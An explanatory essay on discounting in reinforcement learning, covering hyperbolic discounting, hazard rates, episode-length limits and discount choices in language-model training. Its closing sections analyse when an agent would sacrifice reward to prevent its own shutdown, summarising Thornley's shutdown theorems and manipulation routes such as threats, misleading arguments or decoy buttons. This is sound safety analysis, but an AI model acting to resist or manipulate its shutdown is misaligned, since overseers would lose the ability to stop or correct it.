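In the two-factory example, suppose an action leads, one step later, to a choice between 1 immediately and 2 after another 100 steps. With the good factory's hazard rate of 0.001, waiting is better and the action is worth 1.81. With the bad factory's rate of 0.019, taking the 1 is better and the action is worth 0.98. The average is 1.39. But an owner who doesn't know which factory made the machine has to choose one plan for both cases, and the better plan, waiting, is worth only 1.05. The 1.39 would be correct if the owner learned which factory it was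 before choosing.

### Using a finite number of discount factors

A program can't learn infinitely many Q-values, so Fedus and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over a list of discount factors:

Q ≈ Σ (γ_(i+1) − γ_i) w(γ_i) Q^(γ_i).

Each term treats the Q-value as constant between one discount factor and the next, and the spacing of the factors matters a great deal at long delays. For example, computing the plain average with k = 0.05 from the lower ends of ten equal intervals between 0 and 1 gives a weight of 0.45 at 20 steps instead of 0.50, 0.12 at 100 steps instead of 0.17, and 0.0005 at 1,000 steps instead of 0.02. Only the factors closest to 1 contribute anything at 1,000 steps, and equal spacing provides too few of them. Fedus and colleagues place their points at 1 − b^i for a number b below 1, so the gaps get smaller as the factors approach 1.

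They also limit the largest discount factor, because learning can become unstable as γ approaches 1. Stopping the integral at G instead of 1 gives

G^(1+kt)/(1+kt) = G × g^t/(1+kt),

where g = G^k is the largest discount factor the program learns. (The formula in their appendix leaves out the constant G in front, which makes no difference to any choice.) The cap therefore has the same effect on the agent's choices as a known extra hazard rate of −ln g. With k = 0.05 and g = 0.999, the weight of a reward relative to an immediate one is about 10% too low at 100 steps and 63% too low at 1,000. In return, the agent's expected lifetime becomes finite.

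Using more closely spaced factors below the cap would not restore the long tail, because any positively weighted sum of exponential discount functions with factors no larger than g falls by at least the proportion 1−g at every step.

### The Pathworld test

Fedus and colleagues tested the method in Pathworld, a small environment where the agent makes a single choice of which path to follow. Path a is a² steps long and has a reward of a at the end, so longer paths give larger rewards but expose the agent to more risk. The agent trains without risk, using hyperbolic discounting. It is then tested without discounting, in episodes that each have a hidden hazard rate drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. If the discount function correctly accounts for the risk, the values learned in training should equal the average rewards in the test.

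The true value of path a is a/(1 + 0.05a²). The table compares it with the value that an agent with a single discount factor of 0.975 would assign.

| Path | Length in steps | True value | Value with γ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.22 | 2.66 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.67 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 225 | 1.22 | 0.05 |

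When every path is open, paths 4 and 5 tie for best, and the agent with γ = 0.975 picks path 4. If only paths 1 and 10 were open, it would choose path 1, although path 10 yields 75% more reward on average.

Fedus and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.002 for the hyperbolic estimate and 0.566 for γ = 0.975, the best of the single discount factors they list. A factor of about 0.98 would have lowered the single-factor error to 0.43 over paths 1 to 15 and would also have picked a best path, but no single factor has a much lower error. Lowering the cap on the factors from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the error of the hyperbolic estimate from 0.002 to 0.233, and lowering it to 0.9 raised the error to 2.281.

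These results assume that the agent knows the distribution of hazard rates. When Fedus and colleagues gave the agent a k of 0.1, twice the correct value, the error was 0.493. The error was 0.814 with half the correct value and 1.281 with four times the correct value. They conclude that hyperbolic discounting is more reliable than a single factor even when the prior is wrong, but the single factor of 0.975 had a smaller error than the agents given half and four times the correct k.

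Using the wrong k harms the agents' choices less than it harms their estimates. An agent that doubles k picks path 3 and loses 7% of the best possible reward, one that halves k picks path 6 and loses 4%, and one that quadruples k picks path 2 and loses 25%.

When Fedus and colleagues drew the hazard rate from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975. A well-chosen single factor is almost as accurate in this case, but choosing it requires some knowledge of the risk. With γ = 0.99, the error was 4.029.

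### Atari and Procgen

In 2019 Fedus and colleagues also tried the method on Atari 2600 games, a standard test for learning programs. They started from Rainbow, a strong agent of the time, and gave its neural network a separate set of outputs for each discount factor. These outputs shared most of the network, so the extra Q-values added little computation. They trained the hyperbolic agent three times on each of 19 randomly chosen games, and it scored higher than Rainbow on 14.

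The hyperbolic agent differed from Rainbow both in what it learned and in how it chose actions. To separate these effects, Fedus and colleagues trained another agent that learned all the same Q-values but acted only on those with the largest discount factor. It did nearly as well as the hyperbolic agent, and its average score was higher than Rainbow's in 39 of 60 games and lower in 18. The gains therefore came mainly from learning over many horizons, which probably helps the shared part of the network pick out useful features of the screen.

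Atari games are a poor test of whether hyperbolic choices help, because they have no hidden hazard rate that changes between episodes. The cap on the discount factor also removes most of the hyperbola's tail. Fedus and colleagues list a largest factor of 0.99 and a k of 0.01 for their multi-horizon agents. If the hyperbolic agent used the same settings, it gave a reward 500 steps away at most 0.7% of the weight of an immediate reward, whereas a true hyperbola would give it 17%.

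*Multi-Horizon Learning in Procedurally-Generated Environments for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)* (Ali, Duong and colleagues, 2023) reports a different result on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. Agents were trained on some levels and tested on others. The multi-horizon agents learned with five discount factors from 0.906 to 0.99. Overall, agents that acted on the hyperbolic average did better than those that acted on the largest factor and better than ordinary agents with γ = 0.99, though no method was best in every game.

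Ali (2023), in *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that learning over many horizons is not enough by itself and that how the agent then chooses its actions also matters. Ali suggests that hyperbolic discounting should help in unfamiliar levels, where the agent is unsure how dangerous its environment is. Ali summarises an earlier study by Nafi, Ali and Hsu, which found that a hyperbolic method also improved on its baselines in Procgen when the agent learned a policy directly instead of choosing actions by their Q-values.

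There is a simpler explanation for the 2023 result. All five discount factors were 0.99 or lower, so the hyperbolic agent gave more relative weight to near rewards than the agent that used only the largest factor. Its advantage must have come from this weighting, and a single factor between 0.906 and 0.99 might have worked equally well. Ali and colleagues found that even acting on the smallest factor sometimes beat the ordinary agent. To show that uncertainty about the hazard is responsible, an experiment would have to compare the hyperbolic agent with the best single factor, and then vary how much the hazard differs between levels.

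Ali also proposes estimating the hazard rate directly from how long episodes last. If the rate were known, an agent could go back to a single matching discount factor.

### Restarting the hyperbola at every decision

The Pathworld agent decides once, at the start of the episode. An agent that plays a whole game with this method averages its Q-values in the same way at every step, so it has a sliding discount function that restarts at each decision.

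The effect on a later choice follows from the two discount formulas, although Fedus and colleagues do not work out an example. Suppose k = 0.05, the agent has survived 100 steps, and it can choose either a reward of 1 in one step or a reward of 1.5 in 20 steps.

- The restarting agent still uses k = 0.05. It values the 1 at 1/1.05 = 0.95 and the 1.5 at 1.5/2 = 0.75, so it takes the 1.
- An updating agent has lowered k to 0.05/(1 + 0.05 × 100), or 0.0083. It values the 1 at 0.99 and the 1.5 at 1.29, so it waits.

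If the environment drew one hazard rate from Sozou's prior at the start, the updating agent's figures are the correct expected rewards at this point, and the restarting agent gives up 23% of the expected reward it could have had. It also abandons its own plan, since at the start of the episode it would have preferred a reward of 1.5 at step 120 (valued at 0.214) to a reward of 1 at step 101 (valued at 0.165).

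The equivalence between hyperbolic discounting and an uncertain hazard rate still holds for a fixed policy evaluated from the start of the episode, but it does not justify reapplying the initial discount function at every later step.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* makes the same criticism and corrects the method. It credits Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl with pointing out in 2022 that a hyperbolic agent needs a policy that depends on time. The corrected agent receives the number of steps since the start as an extra input, and at age a it changes the weight on each discount factor from w_i to

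w_i γ_i^a / Σ_j w_j γ_j^a.

This is the same update that the owner of the machine made about the two factories, applied to a list of discount factors.

When the paper's agent updates its estimates, it first works out which action the combined agent would take next, then uses that action for every discount factor. This also keeps it from adding up the values of different policies.

The researchers compared the corrected agent with the restarting version on 50 Atari games, using three training runs per game, ten discount factors up to 0.999 and k = 0.05. The corrected agent scored higher in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. Part of this improvement came from its access to the step number. When the restarting agent also received the step number, the corrected agent scored higher in 33 games and the median improvement fell to 8%.

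The remaining gain may not have come from consistency itself. The scores add up rewards over the whole game without discounting, so they favour far-sighted agents. With k = 0.05, the restarting agent always discounts the next step by nearly 5%, while the corrected agent's rate falls well below 1% during a long game. An agent with a long horizon from the start might do as well. In 36 games, the corrected agent did beat one that acted only on the largest discount factor, but that agent did not receive the step number. The 40 wins over an ordinary agent with γ = 0.99 have the same problem. A fairer comparison would give every agent the step number and tune each one's horizon separately.

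### Splitting a long horizon into parts

Some researchers use many discount factors only to make learning easier, while the agent's goal is still to maximize geometrically discounted reward. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019) introduced a method for this called TD(Δ) in *Separating value functions across time-scales*. The agent learns the value for a short horizon and the differences between each horizon and the next longer one, then adds these together to get the long-horizon value.

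Let V_1 and V_2 be a policy's values with discount factors γ_1 and γ_2, where γ_2 is larger, and let W = V_2 − V_1. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other cancels the immediate reward and leaves

W(s) = E[(γ_2 − γ_1) V_1(s′) + γ_2 W(s′)].

The difference therefore has its own Bellman equation, in which the shorter-horizon value serves as the reward. For the machine that yields 1 per step, with discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, V_1 is 50 and V_2 is 100. The equation is then W = 0.01 × 50 + 0.99W, which gives W = 50, the difference between V_2 and V_1.

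Romoff and colleagues prove that, for linear estimates, TD(Δ) gives exactly the same result as ordinary learning if the program uses the same learning rate for each part and matches the other settings. Any advantage comes from treating the parts differently. Short-horizon values settle quickly, so the program can learn them faster and use them to help estimate the longer ones. But any error in the short-horizon values then spreads to the longer ones.

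Romoff and colleagues tested two versions of TD(Δ) on nine difficult Atari games, training each ten times and doubling the horizon from each part to the next. Both versions significantly improved the final scores in *Qbert*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Hero*, where rewards are frequent. They did worse than the ordinary agent in *Zaxxon* and *Wizard of Wor*, where the agent receives only about one reward per 100 steps. In *Zaxxon*, the ordinary agent scored 7,366 and the two versions scored 396 and 3,291. Lengthening the shortest horizon raised the scores in these two games to about the ordinary agent's level, which suggests that the very short horizons had caused the low scores.

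### Learning the weights

In Fedus and colleagues' method, the prior over the hazard rate fixes the weights. More recent methods let the agent choose them according to its situation. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) motivates this with a choice between an immediate reward of 10 and a path that yields nothing, then 50, then −50. An agent takes the path only if its discount factor is between about 0.28 and 0.72. With a smaller factor, the 50 is worth too little, and with a larger one, the loss that follows cancels too much of it. As the discount factor rises, the agent therefore switches from the immediate reward to the path and then back again.

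The agent learns separate Q-values for ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1. A small network uses the current state to weight each factor. The agent trains this network to make the combined value predict the total undiscounted reward. The weights therefore reflect which horizons are useful in a given state, and no longer represent a belief about being stopped.

Samiei and colleagues tested the program on three grid-world tasks in sequence. In the first, it collected 40 scattered rewards. In the second, it reached a distant goal while avoiding lava. In the third, it had to reach a large reward before it disappeared and then gather several small ones. The best single horizons were 16 to 32 steps in the first task and 128 steps in the last, so no single discount factor suited all three.

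Across ten training runs, the program adapted to each task and earned between 36 and 40 points per episode, close to the scores of agents using the best single discount factors. The weights were less consistent: on the last task, two runs put most weight on the best factor, two on nearby factors, and five on factors that work poorly alone. Every run still learned to reach the large reward in time, even where an agent using only the favoured factor failed to, so the mixture must do more than find one good factor.

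The researchers also helped the program at each change of task by resetting its exploration and giving it a learning rate they had chosen for the new task. An agent that had to detect these changes on its own would face a harder problem.

Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026), in *Q(γ_H)*, set the weights by a formula instead of learning them. Their agent gives more weight to large discount factors when one action looks clearly better than the rest, and to small ones when the actions look about equally good. This keeps the agent's horizon short early in training, when all the estimates are poor.

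They compared it with agents that each used the best of five fixed discount factors, a high standard because the best was chosen after seeing the results. In *MountainCar*, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the new agent needed 6.0% fewer steps over all of training than the best fixed-factor agent, and in a similar swinging task it needed 2.1% fewer. It did slightly worse than the best fixed-factor agent in several other tasks, including a simulated moon landing and a walk along the edge of a cliff. The new agent looks further ahead as it becomes surer what to do, which would be a mistake if it were also learning that its episodes tend to end soon.

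## Learning when episode lengths are random or cut off

An agent that has seen many episodes end can plan directly from their lengths, without a prior over hazard rates or a set of discount factors. If H is the number of steps in an episode and the agent's actions do not affect it, the weight of the reward at step h is P(H ≥ h). This is the survival function again, with steps numbered from 1 instead of 0.

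Conversely, any list of weights that starts at 1 and falls to 0 without ever rising corresponds to a distribution of episode lengths, in which the chance of lasting exactly h steps is the weight on step h minus the weight on step h+1. The weights add up to the average length. *PS-PPO* (2026), a method for training language models, uses this sum to control how much of each answer it learns from on average. It learns from each answer only up to a random cut, and chooses the chances of reaching each position so that they add up to a fixed budget.

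### Planning backwards

Suppose the machine lasts one step with probability 0.6, two steps with probability 0.1 and three steps with probability 0.3. The weights are then 1, 0.4 and 0.3. At each step the owner can run the machine normally, for a reward of 1, or set it up for a special order. Setting up earns no reward, but the machine then spends the next step filling the order, which earns a reward of 3.

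The owner can find the best plan by working backward from the last step. At each earlier step, the owner multiplies the value of what follows by the chance of surviving one more step, given survival so far. This chance is 0.4 after the first step and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 after the second.

1. At step 3 nothing follows, so running normally is worth 1 and setting up is worth 0.
2. At step 2, running normally is worth 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75, and setting up is worth 0.75 × 3 = 2.25.
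3. At step 1, running normally is worth 1 + 0.4 × 2.25 = 1.9, and setting up is worth 0.4 × (3 + 0.75 × 1) = 1.5.

The best plan is to run normally at step 1 and set up at step 2. The original weights give it the same value: 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9.

The best action changes between steps 1 and 2 even though the machine's condition stays the same, so the agent needs a separate table of values for each step. It must also apply each survival chance to one step only. In contrast, the agents that Gan and colleagues study apply the current step's factor to every future step. With a factor of 0.4 at step 1 and 0.75 at step 2, such an agent would plan at step 1 to run normally throughout, but would switch to setting up at step 2.

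Mandal and colleagues turn the backward calculation into a learning algorithm for an agent that does not know how its environment responds to its actions. The agent estimates the probabilities by counting how often each action led to each state. After every episode, it recalculates its tables from last to first. To encourage exploration, it adds a bonus to the value of actions it has seldom tried, and the bonus shrinks as the counts grow. The algorithm extends UCB-VI, which is for episodes of a fixed, known length.

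If episodes have no maximum length, there is no last step to start from, so the agent picks a small number Δ and keeps tables only until the remaining weights add up to at most Δ. After that it acts arbitrarily. Since no reward in the model exceeds 1, this lowers the average reward per episode by at most Δ. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent needs 67 tables for Δ = 0.01 and 89 for Δ = 0.001. If the weight on step h is 1/h², it needs about 100 and 1,000 tables for the same two values.

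The method excludes exact hyperbolic weights because their sum is infinite, so truncating it at any point would omit an infinite amount of weight. Capping the episode length makes the sum finite but hardly helps. With k = 0.01 and a cap of a million steps, the agent would still need about 990,000 tables to reduce the omitted weight to 1.

### How quickly the agent learns

Mandal and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total reward that the agent misses over T episodes compared with the best policy. In an environment with S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that for large T the regret is at most

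- √(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5 for geometric weights, and
- √(SA) × T^(p/(2p−1)) for weights of h^(−p), where p is at least 2.

Cutting the bound on the average loss per episode to a tenth takes a hundred times as many episodes with geometric weights, and a thousand times as many with p = 2. As p falls towards 1, where the average length becomes infinite, the exponent approaches 1 and the bound no longer guarantees that the agent improves.

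The agent can also estimate the distribution of episode lengths as it learns, using the lengths from one block of episodes to plan in the next, which is twice as long. Estimating the distribution leaves the geometric bound unchanged apart from logarithmic factors, but for p = 2 it raises the exponent from 2/3 to 3/4.

These bounds compare the agent with the best policy that does not know how long each episode will be. Mandal and colleagues also state that the bounds hold against policies that know each length in advance, but the three-step machine is a counterexample. An owner who knew the length could earn 1, 3 or 4 in episodes of one, two or three steps, respectively, for an average of 2.1. Nobody without this knowledge can average more than 1.9, so the regret grows by at least 0.2 per episode however much the agent learns.

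Mandal and colleagues tested the algorithm in Taxi, a five-by-five grid where a driver picks up a passenger and delivers them to one of four places. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a delivery gives 20. Each test lasted 100 episodes of random length, and they repeated it ten times. At γ = 0.95, where episodes average 20 steps, the new algorithm had less regret than versions of UCB-VI that planned for 10, 20 or 30 steps. With polynomial weights, which have the longest tails, the new algorithm only matched the best version of UCB-VI. The tests are far too short to check the bounds, because Taxi has 500 states and six actions, and the geometric bound at γ = 0.95 applies only after about 10^14 episodes.

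### Why the average length is a poor guide

A simpler approach would be to plan as if every episode had the average length, which is 1.7 steps for the three-step machine. An owner who rounds this to two would set up at once, expecting to earn 3, but would earn 1.5 on average instead of 1.9.

The error can be much larger when a few very long episodes pull up the average. Take the gamma prior with shape 1.1 and a mean hazard of 0.01, which gives an average of 1,100 steps although half of all episodes end within about 97. Suppose the agent must choose one of three rewards:

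| Reward | Value if every episode lasts 1,100 steps | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 |
| 100 after 1,000 steps | 100 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 after 2,000 steps | 0 | 39 |

An agent that plans with the average episode length takes the reward of 100, which is the worst choice. It gives that reward full weight, though the episode will probably end before the agent can collect it, and ignores a later reward that is worth the risk. If it planned with the median of 97 steps, it would take the reward of 10.

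Mandal and colleagues also reject planning for a length that no episode is likely to exceed. To be 99% sure that none of 1,000 episodes runs longer than planned, this agent would have to plan for almost four million steps, compared with about 1,150 if the discount factor were known to be 0.99.

### Time limits and true endings

Programmers often stop training episodes after a fixed number of steps so that the agent restarts elsewhere and gets more varied experience. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues call it a common mistake to treat such a cut-off as a true ending, with no further reward.

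Suppose the machine yields 1 per step forever and the programmer wants a discount factor of 0.99, so its value is 100. Training stops every 100 steps, and the agent cannot see the clock. If the program treats the cut-off as a true ending, then at one step in 100 it learns that the machine is worth 1, and at the others that it is worth 1 + 0.99V. On average,

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99V,

which gives a value of about 50. The time limit has added a 1% stopping chance that the programmer never intended.

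In environments with more than one state, this apparent stopping chance depends on what the agent does. Pardo and colleagues point out that if an agent stays in its starting state for all T steps, the apparent stopping chance there is 1/T per step. If it always leaves at once, no episode ends in that state. The apparent stopping chance therefore changes as the agent learns, which can make training unstable.

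The remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, Pardo and colleagues include the remaining time in the agent's input. In one of their examples, the agent can stay put for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every remaining step. In a ten-step episode, an agent that can see the time left waits and jumps at the last step, while one that can't see it does best by never jumping.

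On 19 simulated control tasks, a standard learning program performed significantly better and more stably when it received the time left in the episode as an input. The difference was greatest without discounting, where the program often failed badly if it lacked this input. One task rewards a one-legged robot for hopping forward. In 300-step episodes, the robot with this input learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain some extra distance.

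Falling over at step 300 is a problem if the robot is supposed to keep going. When the time limit exists only for training, Pardo and colleagues include the value of what would happen after the cut-off. The program adds γ times the estimated value of the state the agent has reached to the last reward, as it would at any other step. It uses the last reward alone only when the episode truly ends. For the machine, this restores V = 1 + 0.99V and the correct value of 100. With this change, a robot trained only on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

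For the estimate to be reliable, the agent needs some experience of what comes after the cut-off. If training episodes last ten steps and always begin with an untouched machine, the agent can finish the ten-step refit but never receives the doubled income. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting state, so in this example some episodes would start with a refitted machine.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) includes the value of a segment's last state in its standard formula for learning from partial episodes.

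### Discount factors for language models

Developers face the same choices when they train language models by reinforcement learning. A step is usually one token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one answer or one run of a tool-using agent. The model often gets a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Most of this training does not discount. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that standard training from human feedback had not used discount rates, and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes γ = 1 as common. Without discounting, a correct answer receives the same reward after 10,000 tokens as after 100, and *TPPO* (2026) explains that the value of an unfinished answer is the chance that it will turn out correct. Setting γ = 1 corresponds to an episode with no risk of stopping before the model reaches its length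 limit.

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) shorten a model's answers by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor γ below 1, once for each token of reasoning. This gives the model the same objective as if each reasoning token had a 1−γ chance of ending the attempt with no reward for correctness. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, discounting cut one model's average answer from 218 tokens to 170, while its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On harder problems, the average fell from 491 tokens to 385 and accuracy from 64.80% to 64.55%.

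The discount factor γ has to be very close to 1. At γ = 0.9999, saving 100 tokens is worth about a 1% relative loss of accuracy, but at γ = 0.99 the same saving is worth a 63% loss. Ayoub and colleagues reported the setting that gave the shortest answers while maintaining training accuracy, so their results depend on careful tuning. When they discounted the whole response instead of just the reasoning, the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

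According to *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a lower discount factor on the reward for correctness made a model quickly give up on approaches that did not seem to lead directly to an answer. An agent that expected to be stopped soon would have reason to do the same.

### What happens at the length limit

Without discounting, the length limit determines how far ahead the model can usefully plan. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) uses a limit of 16,000 tokens, and fewer than 10% of answers exceeded it at the start of training. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) compares limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and finds that the shortest substantially harms complex reasoning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) sets limits of 30,000 tokens and 60 tool calls.

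The developers must also decide how to score an answer that is unfinished when it reaches the limit. Suppose a short method always finishes and is right 60% of the time. A long method finishes within the limit 20% of the time and is right in 90% of those cases. If it could continue past the limit, it would be right in 70% of the remaining cases.

- If unfinished answers count as wrong, the long method is worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the short one looks much better. The limit acts as a true ending.
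- If training ignores unfinished answers, the long method appears to be worth 0.9. The model learns only from the episodes that ended in time.
- If the program carries on the value estimate, the long method is worth 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74. This is correct if users will let the model finish.

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and university researchers, started by penalising unfinished answers. Ignoring them instead raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. The final recipe uses a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to a full point at 20,480. A correct answer normally scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so at 18,432 tokens they score 0.5 and −1.5. The penalty is a deduction for length, not a termination probability, because stopping a wrong answer early would not lower its score.

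Penalising unfinished answers sometimes works better than ignoring them. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) warns that penalties can add a lot of noise to training, but it also reports a comparison in which the model trained with them wrote shorter answers and still did better, particularly at coding. GRPO, the algorithm that DAPO builds on, cannot estimate the value of the missing part of an answer because it does not learn a value function.

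A harsh penalty for reaching the length limit can encourage guessing. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) scores an overlong answer at −1 and a wrong one at 0, because about 10% of answers in early tests were abnormally long and repetitive. Suppose a model near the limit can either guess, with a 10% chance of being right, or continue, with a 50% chance of finishing correctly and a 50% chance of running out of space. If a correct answer scores 1 and running out scores 0, continuing is worth 0.5 on average and guessing 0.1. If running out scores −1, continuing is worth 0, so guessing is the better choice. *Long-MDR* (2026), a recipe for research agents, also penalises reaching the limit, but only in runs that fail.

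Even a score of 0 for overlong answers can make a model stop earlier than it needs to. *DLER* (2025) describes training with a 4,000-token limit, where the model scored 0 on all 16 attempts at many questions, mostly because every answer was too long. The model therefore learned mainly from easy questions, and its answers settled at about 2,000 tokens. Choosing training questions with a better balance of successes and failures helped it use more of the limit.

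In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), the model works on several problems within a single token budget and scores 0 on any it does not finish. Extra reasoning on one problem is penalized only if it leaves too few tokens for another.

A model can see its own text, so it can learn a fixed limit, but it needs more information if the limit varies. *BudgetThinker* (2025) varies the budget between 2,000 and 6,000 tokens and inserts markers that show what fraction is left, from 7/8 down to 1/8. These markers apply the first of Pardo and colleagues' remedies. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) instead interrupts the reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens to teach the model to handle different lengths. Replacing the interruptions with a length penalty did not improve performance.

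Hardware can also add an unintended chance of stopping. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training on a computer cluster where a more urgent job or a fault may interrupt an answer at any time. If the system restarted interrupted answers from scratch, short answers would be more likely to finish, and the model would learn to write more of them. Suppose interruptions come once per 100,000 tokens on average, and the model is equally likely to begin an answer of 10,000 tokens or one of 100,000. The short answer has a 90% chance of finishing uninterrupted and the long one 37%, so 71% of the finished answers would be short. DeepSeek avoids this by saving every token as the model produces it and resuming from the same place.

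## Checking whether the agent can change its own chance of being stopped

Like the other methods so far, planning from a distribution of episode lengths assumes an outside hazard, meaning that the agent's actions cannot change its chance of being stopped. If they can change it, an agent that discounts and an agent that might really be stopped can make different choices.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step, does not discount, and has a 0.01 chance of being stopped after each step. Its expected total reward is 100. If it could cut the chance to 0.001, its expected total would be 1,000, so it would give up as much as 900 to do so. An agent with γ = 0.99 that nothing can stop also values its future at 100, but it would give up nothing to avoid being stopped, because its chance of being stopped is already zero.

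The constant-hazard proof fails here because it uses the same survival function for every policy. The survival function is S(t) = 0.999^t for a policy that gives up reward now for protection, and S(t) = 0.99^t for one that does not. The two agents make the same choices between dated rewards, but they would choose differently if offered protection in exchange for 50 units of reward.

### Combining a discount factor with a real risk

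Now suppose the agent discounts by γ and also faces a real stopping chance p. Its future is worth 1/(1−γ(1−p)), and removing the risk raises this to 1/(1−γ). The difference is the most it would pay for complete protection. With p = 0.01, the figures are:

| Discount factor γ | Value with the risk | Value without the risk | Most the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 100 | 49.7 |
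| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 | 909 |

The agent with γ = 0.9 cares mainly about the next ten steps, and a 1% risk per step of being stopped rarely matters over so short a time. The agent with γ = 0.999 cares about the next thousand steps, and it will probably never reach most of them unless it removes the risk.

If an agent discounts only because it expects to be stopped, its pure discount factor is 1, meaning it has no impatience of its own. Such an agent seems impatient but may be willing to give up the most to keep running. Measuring how steeply an agent discounts therefore does not show how it will respond to a chance to prevent its own shutdown.

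### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, finds the same trade-off in a much wider class of agents. The problem is to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley is concerned with agents that have a model of their own shutdown and a means of preventing it. Present-day game-playing programs such as DeepMind's MuZero have neither, so they are easy to shut down.

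His first theorem covers cases where the agent can affect only the chance that someone presses the button. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing or try to cause it. The agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and will try to cause it if it prefers what it expects when somebody does. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers better chances of outcomes it likes, and does not mind manipulating the button as such.

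The second theorem explains why an agent will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and among runs of the same length, it prefers those that yield more facts. A short run and a long run can each yield from 0 to 5 facts, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long run. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of these pairs.

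The third theorem adds the cost of manipulating the button. Thornley writes each run as a list of utilities, which measure how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. The list ends in "shutdown" if someone presses the button. The theorem has five assumptions:

- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what other options it has.
- **Pareto Indifference:** the agent is indifferent between runs that have the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time.
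- **Completeness:** given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Patience:** starting from a run with utility i at one step and j at a later one, the agent would give up e at the earlier step to gain ke at the later one. It would also refuse an extra e at the earlier step if this cost it le at the later one.

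The agent therefore either prefers (i−e, j+ke) to (i, shutdown), or prefers (i, shutdown) to (i+e, j−le). The full theorem allows any other utilities before, between and after these two steps.

For example, let i and j both be 10, let e be 6, and let ke and le both be 10. An agent that discounts geometrically is patient enough for this example if γ is above 0.6. The proof then has three steps:

1. By completeness, the agent prefers (10, 10) to (10, shutdown), prefers the reverse, or is indifferent.
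2. Suppose it likes (10, 10) at least as much as (10, shutdown). Patience makes it prefer (4, 20) to (10, 10), so by transitivity it prefers (4, 20) to (10, shutdown). It would give up 6 at the first step for a run in which nobody presses the button.
3. Suppose instead that it prefers (10, shutdown) to (10, 10). Patience makes it prefer (10, 10) to (16, 0), so it prefers (10, shutdown) to (16, 0). It would give up 6 at the first step for a run in which somebody does press the button.

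The sacrifice e can be anything below 10γ, so a more patient agent would give up more.

This proof relies partly on the extra 10 at the second step. An agent that is exactly indifferent between (10, 10) and (10, shutdown) accepts (4, 20) only because of the extra 10, and would accept the same trade if there were no button. So the theorem does not show how much reward an agent would give up just to survive, though the table above does show this for an agent with positive rewards.

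Thornley gives an example in which an agent does give something up to avoid being shut down. The agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and it regards being shut down at the second step as no worse than discovering nothing there. It would therefore give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent the shutdown and discover 101 at the second. This requires a γ of only about 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the agent would give up 99 facts.

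### Possible ways out

Thornley intends the theorems as a guide to solutions, since an agent that never manipulates its button must violate at least one of the conditions. He considers making agents too impatient to make the sacrifices that manipulation requires, but worries that this would also make them less useful.

The ten-step refit that doubles a machine's income shows how impatience can deter manipulation but also prevent useful work. If the machine also has a 1% chance of being stopped at each step, an agent with γ = 0.9 would pay at most 0.83 to remove that risk, so a cost of 1 would deter it. But this agent is also too impatient to refit the machine. An agent with γ = 0.95 would refit it, and would pay up to 5.7 to remove the risk. So impatience can deter a useful agent only if people can keep the cost of manipulation above what that agent would pay.

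One could also train the agent to dislike manipulating the button. Thornley objects that it might learn to avoid only the methods it encountered in training. A capable agent has many others, such as misleading arguments, threats or a decoy button. The aversion might also be too weak when the agent finds an unusually large opportunity. The third theorem makes both worries more serious, because a patient agent would sacrifice a lot to find a new method or override its aversion.

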